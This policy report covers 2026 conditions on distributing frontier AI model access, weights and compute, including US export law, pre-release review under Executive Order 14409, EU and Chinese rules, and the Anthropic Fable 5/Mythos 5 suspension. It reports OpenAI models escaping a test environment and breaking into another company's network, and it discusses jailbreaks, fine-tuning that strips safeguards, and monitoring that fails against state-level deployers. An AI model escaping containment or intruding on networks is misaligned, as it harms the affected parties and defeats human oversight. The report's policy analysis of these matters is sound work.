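# Conditions on distributing frontier AI model access, weights and computing power to outside parties

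## What developers supply to outsiders and where a regulator can intervene

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar all foreign nationals from its two most advanced systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for every customer the same day (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The department had lifted the order by July 1 (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

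An order of this kind is a distribution condition, a rule that permits a transfer to an outside party only if someone meets stated requirements. An outside party is any recipient other than the developer, including customers, business partners, governments and auditors. Such conditions matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

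Conditions on distribution are meant to prevent misuse and theft, but they can also limit the benefits of AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, addressed both concerns in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It argued that advanced models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks, and that every export adds some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country. It also conceded that the world cannot get the full economic and social benefit of these models unless foreign organizations obtain them, or the chips to make them, in large quantities. How far a rule can reduce the risks while preserving the benefits depends a good deal on what the developer supplies.

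### Hosted access, weights and remote compute

Hosted access means using a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. Users type into an app or have a program send requests through a programming interface (an API), and they receive only the model's answers.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. According to the BIS framework, an algorithm adjusts these numbers repeatedly during training until the model's output becomes useful. The model's design and code are often public, or a competitor can reconstruct them for much less than a new training run costs, so the weights are the part worth guarding. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Weights that the developer publishes for anyone to download are called open weights.

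Remote compute is processing power that a customer rents over a network, on chips in someone else's data center. The customer brings its own code and data and may never use a model the supplier built.

| | Hosted access | Weights | Remote compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient holds | Answers, and an account that the supplier can close | A working copy of the model | Chip time, and whatever it produces with that time |
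| Can the supplier see the use? | Yes, if it keeps prompts and answers | No, unless the recipient reports it | In outline: chip-hours, power, network traffic |
| Can the supplier stop the use? | Yes, within hours | Hardly; it can withhold updates or sue | Yes, but finished work has already left |
| Who else must cooperate? | Cloud hosts, and firms that build the model into their own products | Every holder of a copy | Other providers to whom a refused customer can turn |

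The host of a model has the fullest view of how it is used. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study and stop attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and it admits that this requirement hurts it somewhat with customers. A host that retains no data can examine each request only while processing it.

A company that rents out chips sees much less. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), providers already record the type of chip, the hours used, the wiring between chips, the power draw and the network traffic for billing and fraud detection. In cooperative settings, software trained on such signals has told AI training apart from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested the method against a customer who disguises its workload. Each provider's records also cover only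 its own machines.

A supplier may be able to see a use without being able to stop it. A host can revoke an account in minutes, but the customer keeps the answers it already has. A chip provider can end a rental, but a customer who has finished training will have already copied the new weights elsewhere. A supplier that has handed over weights has almost no power to stop their use. It can sue a recipient it knows, but it usually doesn't know who has received open weights.

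Hosted access is a weaker point for regulators to intervene than it looks, because everything they can learn from a host depends on the host's cooperation and honesty. The companion paper *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the deployer who runs it for others, the user who queries it, and the person who retrains it or builds tools around it. It rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or limiting the use of models. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, and none holds up against a deployer with the resources of a state. These are mostly one researcher's ratings (a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five), but the pattern is hard to dispute.

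It is also harder to establish the identity of a hosted model's users than that of training customers, who tend to be large and commit to long jobs. A hosted model receives large numbers of small requests, many of them from programs. Monitoring each request also affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring a training run.

A regulator can intervene at different times for hosted access, weights and computing power. It can order a host to change its practices at any time. For weights, it has to act before a copy leaves the developer, because afterwards it must pursue each holder separately. For computing power, it can act when chips are sold and again during a rental, which is one reason so many proposals concentrate on compute. Ansari's hardware paper makes the usual argument that large training runs need buildings that use enough power to be noticed, sellers can refuse chips to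 a buyer, and regulators can measure computation.

The last of those properties has weakened because a developer can now get more capability out of a model by spending more computation when it is used, for instance by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in one design might take 10<sup>24</sup> in another that uses more computation when it runs. A limit on training computation alone can therefore miss a capable system.

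### Mixed cases

Many contracts combine these kinds of supply. A common example is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. A customer uploads the examples through an interface, the developer trains a variant on its own machines, and the customer queries it there. The weights stay with the developer, so this is hosted access, and the developer can delete the variant at any time. But the variant may no longer refuse what the original refused. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside the model, while controls outside it, such as the power to close an account, can survive. If a regulator approved the original because of its refusals, that approval therefore gives no useful assurance about the variant.

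When a developer sells its model through another company's cloud, the customer still receives only the model's outputs, but the cloud company runs the machines and holds the account records. Depending on the contract, it may be the only party that can identify the user. An order addressed only to the developer may therefore not reach the company that has to carry it out.

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a legal briefing for businesses, warned that a foreign employee might reach a restricted model through an internal tool or an automated agent without logging in to the model itself. The employer then has to find and close that connection.

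Some customers, such as a ministry or a bank, want the model in their own building. The developer can encrypt the weights and rely on hardware that isolates the running model from the rest of the machine, a feature that NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, advertises for its H100 processor. The developer can also issue a software key that expires. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of US export rules, requires the same permission for a key that lets someone use a piece of software as for the software itself. If the government imposes a license requirement after the original shipment, each later key or renewal needs a license. That would restore some power to stop the use, provided that the government treats weights as software. This arrangement still belongs with transfers of weights, because the developer cannot retrieve the copy and the customer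 has plenty of time to attack its protections.

Reserved capacity is the mixed case for computing power. A customer books a whole cluster of chips for months and may control it almost as an owner would. The provider can still cut the power, but it knows less about how the chips are used. The fee is flat, so the bill is the same whether the chips sit idle or train a frontier model, and only power and network readings will show the difference.

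### The parts of a distribution condition

A condition specifies an item, such as a model, a set of weights or an amount of chip time, and a recipient. It may also specify a place, which can mean where the machines are, where the user is, or where the recipient's parent company has its headquarters. It may restrict the purpose, cap the quantity and set a time period. It also requires the supplier, the recipient or an outside auditor to prove compliance.

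Drafters can leave most of these parts out, and each omission widens the rule. The June letter to Anthropic specified two models and "any foreign person" but set no end date and no limit on purpose or quantity. A part can also be present but vague. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" for independent evaluators but never defines it. The analysis also distinguishes evaluators from governments that want to inspect a model and from security teams that use one to repair their own systems. All three may want the same model, but an evaluator might need it without safeguards for a few weeks, and a security team might need it every day for years. A rule that treats them alike will probably fit one of them badly.

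Suppose a cloud company in Ohio wants to rent 800 AI chips, which would stay in its own building, to a Brazilian hospital group for one year so the group can train a model that reads X-rays. Suppose also that the rule allows such rentals without a license up to 1,000 chips, for civilian customers with headquarters outside a list of embargoed countries, as long as the cloud company checks who owns the customer and keeps the records. If the company does both, the deal can go ahead without a license.

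If a firm based in an embargoed country buys the hospital group in the fourth month, the company in Ohio needs a license to continue because the recipient has changed, even though the chips have not moved and the same radiologists log in from São Paulo. If the ownership stays the same but the quantity rises to 1,200 chips, the deal exceeds the ceiling. The group could instead rent 600 chips from each of two providers, and neither would notice a breach unless the rule adds up rentals across providers. If only the burden of proof changes, so that the hospital group certifies its own ownership, the chips, users and purpose stay the same, but the regulator relies on a declaration from a company outside its jurisdiction.

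BIS combined several of these parts in its 2025 framework, which it has since abandoned. The framework required a license to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced models, to any user in any country. Officials were to judge each application by how sensitive the destination was, how much computing power or model performance was involved, and which security measures the recipient had agreed to.

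### Terms from US export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its authority over exports of this kind, and BIS exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations apply to everything in the United States, to US-origin items anywhere in the world, and to some foreign products that depend on US technology. An item subject to the regulations needs a license only if a further rule about the item, its destination, its user or its use requires one. Published software and information mostly fall outside the regulations.

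Part 734 defines exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, including sending a file. A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, and it can occur without the item being moved.

An export can also take place inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Practitioners call this a deemed export. A release happens when inspection reveals the technology or code to the foreign person, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. If a Brazilian engineer on a work visa in California reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen,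 that counts as an export to Brazil. Permanent residents of the United States and people with protected status do not count as foreign persons for this purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

The definition leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Someone who queries a hosted model ordinarily inspects neither its source code nor its weights, so it is far from obvious that ordinary use involves a release. The letter to Anthropic nonetheless demanded a license before any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country), including deemed export or deemed reexport" of the two models, as quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

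An exception for encrypted material matters to anyone who stores weights abroad. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software outside the country is not an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it, no third party receives the means of decryption, and the owner does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. However, knowingly giving out a password or other access information requires the same permission as the technology itself if doing so causes an unauthorized release.

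The regulations list the arms-embargoed countries as Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Rules on chips usually add Macau. They often also cover buyers whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places, so that a Chinese group cannot avoid a requirement by ordering through a subsidiary elsewhere.

A licensing rule tells officials how to review applications. In case-by-case review, they weigh the facts without presuming approval or denial. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. In practice this is close to a ban, though the government can still allow a single transaction without rewriting the rule.

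### Total processing performance

Rules that cap or license computing power need a unit. The US control list has an entry for advanced AI chips, number 3A090, which BIS rewrote in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The entry measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

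A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a factor of 2 because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Chip makers generally do the same, so their advertised speed in trillions of operations per second already includes the 2, and TPP is that speed times the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of these products.

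NVIDIA lists the SXM version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros and doubles its nominal speed. TPP calculations exclude sparsity, so they use half the listed figure, or 1,979 trillion operations per second.

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures also give 15,832. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second with sparsity, which is 989.5 trillion without it, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The formula multiplies speed by bit length so that a chip that doubles its speed by working on numbers half as long does not have a higher TPP. At 64 bits the H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a product of 4,288, so the higher figure of 15,832 is used as its TPP.

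License applicants shipping many chips add up the TPP of each one, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656, and the hypothetical hospital rule's ceiling of 1,000 chips would equal about 15.8 million TPP if the chips were H100s. Setting the ceiling in TPP would keep it meaningful as chips improve, since a provider with chips twice as fast would reach it with 500 of them. TPP is still a crude measure because it records theoretical peak performance and leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two clusters with equal TPP can differ considerably in how well they train or run a large model.

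## Permission before a model is released

A government can set conditions on a frontier model before anyone outside the developer uses it. Supporters and critics both call this licensing, but they use the word for at least four different rules, and much of the dispute over US policy in 2026 depends on which rule they mean.

### Four rules that share a name

Under a license in the strict sense, releasing a model is unlawful until an official permits it. The United States regulates new medicines this way. If the Food and Drug Administration does nothing, the drug stays off the market, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence that the drug is safe and effective.

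A duty to notify requires much less than a license does. The developer tells the government what it is about to release, or has just released, and can go ahead unless someone finds a separate legal ground to stop it. Some notification rules add a waiting period, which makes them more like a license. For example, companies planning a large merger in the United States have to file papers and usually wait 30 days, but officials who want to block the deal must go to court.

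When a standard is enforced after release, the company and the regulator need no contact beforehand. American car makers, for example, certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator checks later and penalizes breaches. Such a standard often comes with a power to withdraw products from the market, as with car recalls. If officials have this power without a standard, they can order a product withdrawn without having published the grounds for doing so.

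### The argument for a license

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) made an early case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper with 24 authors, some employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and have a way to ensure compliance. Licensing was one option, alongside self-regulation and a supervisor that could impose penalties. The paper noted that aviation, banking and drug manufacturing already require licenses, but warned that heavy rules could slow innovation and that companies could capture the regulator.

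The argument needs four premises:

1. Some releases can do great harm.
2. Nobody can undo the harm afterwards.
3. An official can tell the dangerous release from the harmless one beforehand.
4. The rule binds the developers who matter.

The claim about great harm has become much easier to defend since 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An attacker could use the same skill to break in. The usual objection is that defenders need it too. OpenAI made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol, describing the model as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT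 product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). But repairs take time to write and install, so the objection supports giving defenders access first more than giving it to everybody at once.

In a second incident, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network. Five Democratic senators cited this in an August letter as proof that the government cannot be passive (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). A license for release would not have applied, however, because the models had not yet been released. Preventing the incident would have taken a license for development, which Anderljung and colleagues also considered and which would cover much more of a company's daily work.

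The premise that nobody can undo the harm holds for published weights. A developer can shut off a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June, so a power to withdraw access might be enough for hosted models. Defenders of a license reply that a few hours or days of use can be enough to cause permanent harm, such as the theft of data. A delay of some weeks can also reduce the danger from cyberattacks, even if officials never decide whether the model is dangerous, because people can repair flaws in the meantime.

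The weakest premise is probably that officials can foresee a model's dangers. Anderljung and colleagues themselves described an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed until after release. They gave this as a reason to regulate, but it is equally a reason not to rely on a single decision before release. They proposed combining assessment before release with outside scrutiny and continued monitoring afterwards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, raised a related problem in a letter to the White House in May. The abilities of current systems depend on the model, the software built around it and the computing power it uses, so reviewing only the model can miss what the whole system does. The group recommended choosing developers for review instead of individual models. That would avoid some of the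 problem, though a good opinion of a company is weak evidence that its next release is harmless.

How accurate a test must be depends on the stakes. Suppose officials can already withdraw a model after release and are deciding whether to add a license. Let *p* be the share of releases that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous releases that the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless releases that it wrongly holds back. Let *H* be the harm from a dangerous release, *r* the fraction of that harm that withdrawal would prevent, and *D* the cost of holding back a harmless model. Leaving aside the cost of running the tests, the license is worth adding when

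*p* × *s* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

The left side is the harm that only the license prevents, and the right side is the harm done by false alarms. In an invented example, 2% of releases are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of those but also holds back 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 releases, it stops 16 of the 20 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Although most of the models it stops are harmless, if withdrawal prevents no harm, as is roughly true of open weights, the license is worthwhile as long as a dangerous release does more than about six times as much harm as a needless delay. If withdrawal would prevent 90% of the harm, as it might with a hosted model, a dangerous release has to be more than about 61 times as harmful as a delay. Nobody knows the true values, but a person can consistently favor a license for publishing weights and oppose one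 for hosted access.

A US license does not bind developers in China, and the five senators wrote that Chinese models are rapidly closing the gap with American ones. The best argument for a license anyway is that a few American companies reach new capabilities first, so holding them back gives everyone else time to prepare. That time can last no longer than the companies' lead, so a license might handicap the companies that obey it and delay the capability by only a few months. A few months may be well worth having for software flaws, because defenders can use them to make repairs. No equivalent repair exists for help with building a biological weapon, so the case for a purely national rule is much weaker there.

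### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In 2026 the Trump administration tried to get this kind of delay without requiring a license. According to Tom's Hardware, an early, unsigned draft of its order would have made vetting mandatory, and a draft that the president abandoned in May gave the government 90 days with each model. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which he signed on June 2, allows up to 30 days and makes participation voluntary for developers.

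The process begins with classified benchmarking. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to devise tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which it becomes a covered frontier model. The tests cover only cyber skills, so a model that gave dangerous help with chemistry or biology but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

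The NSA's director then decides which models exceed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that companies cannot opt out of this part. But the agency presumably cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it, and under the order developers can choose whether to request a determination while a model is under development. The lack of an opt-out therefore matters mostly for models that the NSA can already obtain.

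A participating developer then gives government officials access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", meaning organizations that receive the model before the general public. This access is subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Many news reports described the period as 30 days before public release. But the text doesn't limit how long the model may stay with those partners, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

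The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organizations officials should help get such tools. The order contains no criteria for choosing between applicants. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported.

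The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or distributing AI models. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section, and does not forbid them to restrict a release under another law. A later clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and another prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic's two models, which was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the disclaimer but did not violate its wording.

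Reactions in June were mostly calm. The head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the voluntary and phased approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Unlike the libertarians, the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), worried about possible gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), thought the review windows and partner tiers could become requirements in practice.

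### GPT-5.6, Astra and the unpublished framework

Officials applied that kind of pressure before they finished the framework. On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Gorge News Center put the number at roughly 20 customers, none of which OpenAI had named.

Accounts differ on the government's role in deciding who got access. OpenAI's public statement referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials a list. But The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (relayed in McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). That is stricter than the executive order, under which the developer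 and the government choose together. Altman's public complaint is consistent with the stricter account. He wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

On July 8, twelve days after the preview began, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. OpenAI had said that the arrangement was a short-term step toward a repeatable process and should not become permanent.

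The administration finished the framework around its August 1 deadline. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that an official confirmed this and announced a meeting with industry partners but gave no details of the contents. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the White House then previewed the document to selected technology companies, and that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the conversations. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and its legal basis.

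The framework was still secret on October 13. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

Its use has continued in the meantime. Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release. It was the first model that OpenAI rated as having a critical level of cyber capability. He said the process was not mandatory, "But we of course did it" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*), and called the review productive. Without the framework, outsiders have little way to judge how thorough the review was or what would have happened if it had gone badly.

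On September 29, six companies signed a separate one-page White House accord, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, interpreted it as a move toward companies policing themselves, the opposite direction from the June order. In December the signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The standards carry no penalty for breach, and none of the published commitments requires a company to ask permission before releasing a model.

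### Has the United States acquired a license in practice?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the government's steps, taken together, the functional equivalent of licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company that had just seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's models offline could not realistically treat a request as optional.

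The administration responds that the scheme is voluntary. The White House fact sheet accompanying the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), stresses the clause against mandatory licensing. The order opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through burdensome regulation. When OpenAI limited its launch, the White House described its own role as collaboration with the laboratories.

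The administration is legally correct, since no published rule made it unlawful to release GPT-5.6 without approval, but Conner's description seems closer to how the system worked. The government could withdraw a model at once and had published no criteria for doing so. For any company that would rather ask first than face a shutdown, that power works much like a license requirement. OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about what the model could do in combination with other tools. But Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch and changed course at the government's request, so its own caution does not explain the limited preview. The evidence comes from very few launches and does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

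In some respects a developer is worse off under this arrangement than under an ordinary licensing law, which would normally provide criteria, a deadline, a written decision and an appeal. The five senators asked for most of these in their August letter. They wanted to know how a company could present technical evidence, how quickly officials would decide, and how the government would distinguish an isolated jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) from an unacceptable capability. They also asked under what authority officials had requested changes to models, including any requests made under threat of export controls.

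Conner also fears that officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a competitor's. They could demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release. He does not claim that any of this has happened. Such abuses would be possible under a licensing statute too, but a company or a court could detect them more easily if officials had to publish criteria and reasons. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

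On September 9, a coalition of 28 organizations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that sharing it only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories and may entrench the largest companies' models. A company that hasn't read the rules can't build the tests and waiting time into its schedule, and may learn only at launch that officials have concerns. The difficulty is greater for a developer that publishes weights, because it can't begin with 20 customers and widen access later without changing what it offers.

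It is unclear how much this has hurt anyone so far. If the threshold is high enough, few small developers will build a model that exceeds it, but they cannot check because it is classified. Keeping the test secret is reasonable, because publishing it would show attackers which skills the NSA worries about and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. The coalition accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. But the executive order classifies only the benchmarking, not the framework, and publishing the framework's deadlines, procedures and criteria for trusted partners seems unlikely to help an attacker. The administration has itself worried about rules that protect incumbents. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for regulation that becomes an anticompetitive "moat", according to Baker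 Botts in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The same objection can be made to a framework that only the largest companies have read.

### The European Union and China

The European Union regulates general-purpose models through notification, standards and a power to withdraw them, without requiring a license. Under its AI Act (2024), a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, the level at which the law presumes a "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. It can release the model without waiting for the Commission to respond.

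Those duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a formal dialogue with the developer. The developer also has a right to be heard and can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

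A US company can therefore learn from the AI Act in advance who may act against its model, on what grounds, and how to challenge that action. This does not solve the problem of irreversible harm, because officials in Brussels can act only after they notice a danger.

China comes much closer to requiring a license, although the formal requirement is a filing. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Provincial officials review the application before the national office does, and companies generally wait for the filing to be completed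 before launching. The regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024.

The assessment relies on long lists of test questions. Under a 2024 technical standard, at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. Many of the listed risks concern content, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A company does not need to file a model it uses only internally, however capable the model is.

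China's experience shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before launch without stopping the industry. It is much weaker evidence that officials can foresee a model's dangers, because checking answers against a list is far easier than finding out whether a model can plan a cyberattack that nobody has thought of. It also shows that a state can use its power to approve releases to control models' answers, the abuse Conner fears in the United States.

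### Bills before Congress

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would give the United States explicit law in this area. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, sponsor the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to Obernolte's office, its requirements would increase with the developer's size and include model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The act would also replace differing state rules with a single national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic-risk reporting.

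Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, with 180 days to complete the first three sets (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Under Secretary would also license the independent auditors. Reportable incidents would include theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The sponsors' list of duties does not include getting government permission for each release, so the bill belongs with standards enforced after release.

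The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The act would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model above a computing threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

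Descriptions of the bill disagree on two points. Tom's Hardware gives the maximum penalty for defying an emergency order as $20 million per day, while the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives it as $20 million per violation. The second disagreement, which matters more for safety, is about when the secretary could act. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the secretary could act against a system that *can* cause catastrophic harm. According to Tom's Hardware, the power applies when a deployed model *causes* such harm, which would often be too late.

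An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, goes further than either. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before the models reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, within 360 days of enactment.

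The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September 9. The Kill Switch Act is also only a proposal. Both face an administration that has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, as Baker Botts noted at the end of October.

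## Export licenses for using a hosted model

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export law because Congress had passed no law on releasing AI models. Both models are hosted, so customers received only their answers, and lawyers disagree about whether providing those answers is an export.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work.

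Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), had 90 minutes to comply. It was an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it needs a license for specified transfers, without a published rule. The letter barred Anthropic from supplying either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Read literally, it also covered an American working in Toronto, because Canada is a destination.

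The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Anthropic and Bloomberg both date the shutdown to June 12, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates it a day later.

Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's letter gave a legal finding but no supporting facts. He wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said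 the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said other public models could produce the same results. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* cautioned that almost everything on the public record was secondhand, much of it from parties with an interest in how people understood the episode.

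On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, saying the department would no longer require a license to supply Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's foreign employees. He cited "significant progress" in daily talks and a commitment from Anthropic to work with the government on its releases, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He also reserved the right to change the scope of the requirements, Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported. For four days, Mythos 5 was available to the listed organizations while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, remained unavailable. This makes some sense, because the government could check a short list of organizations but not the general public.

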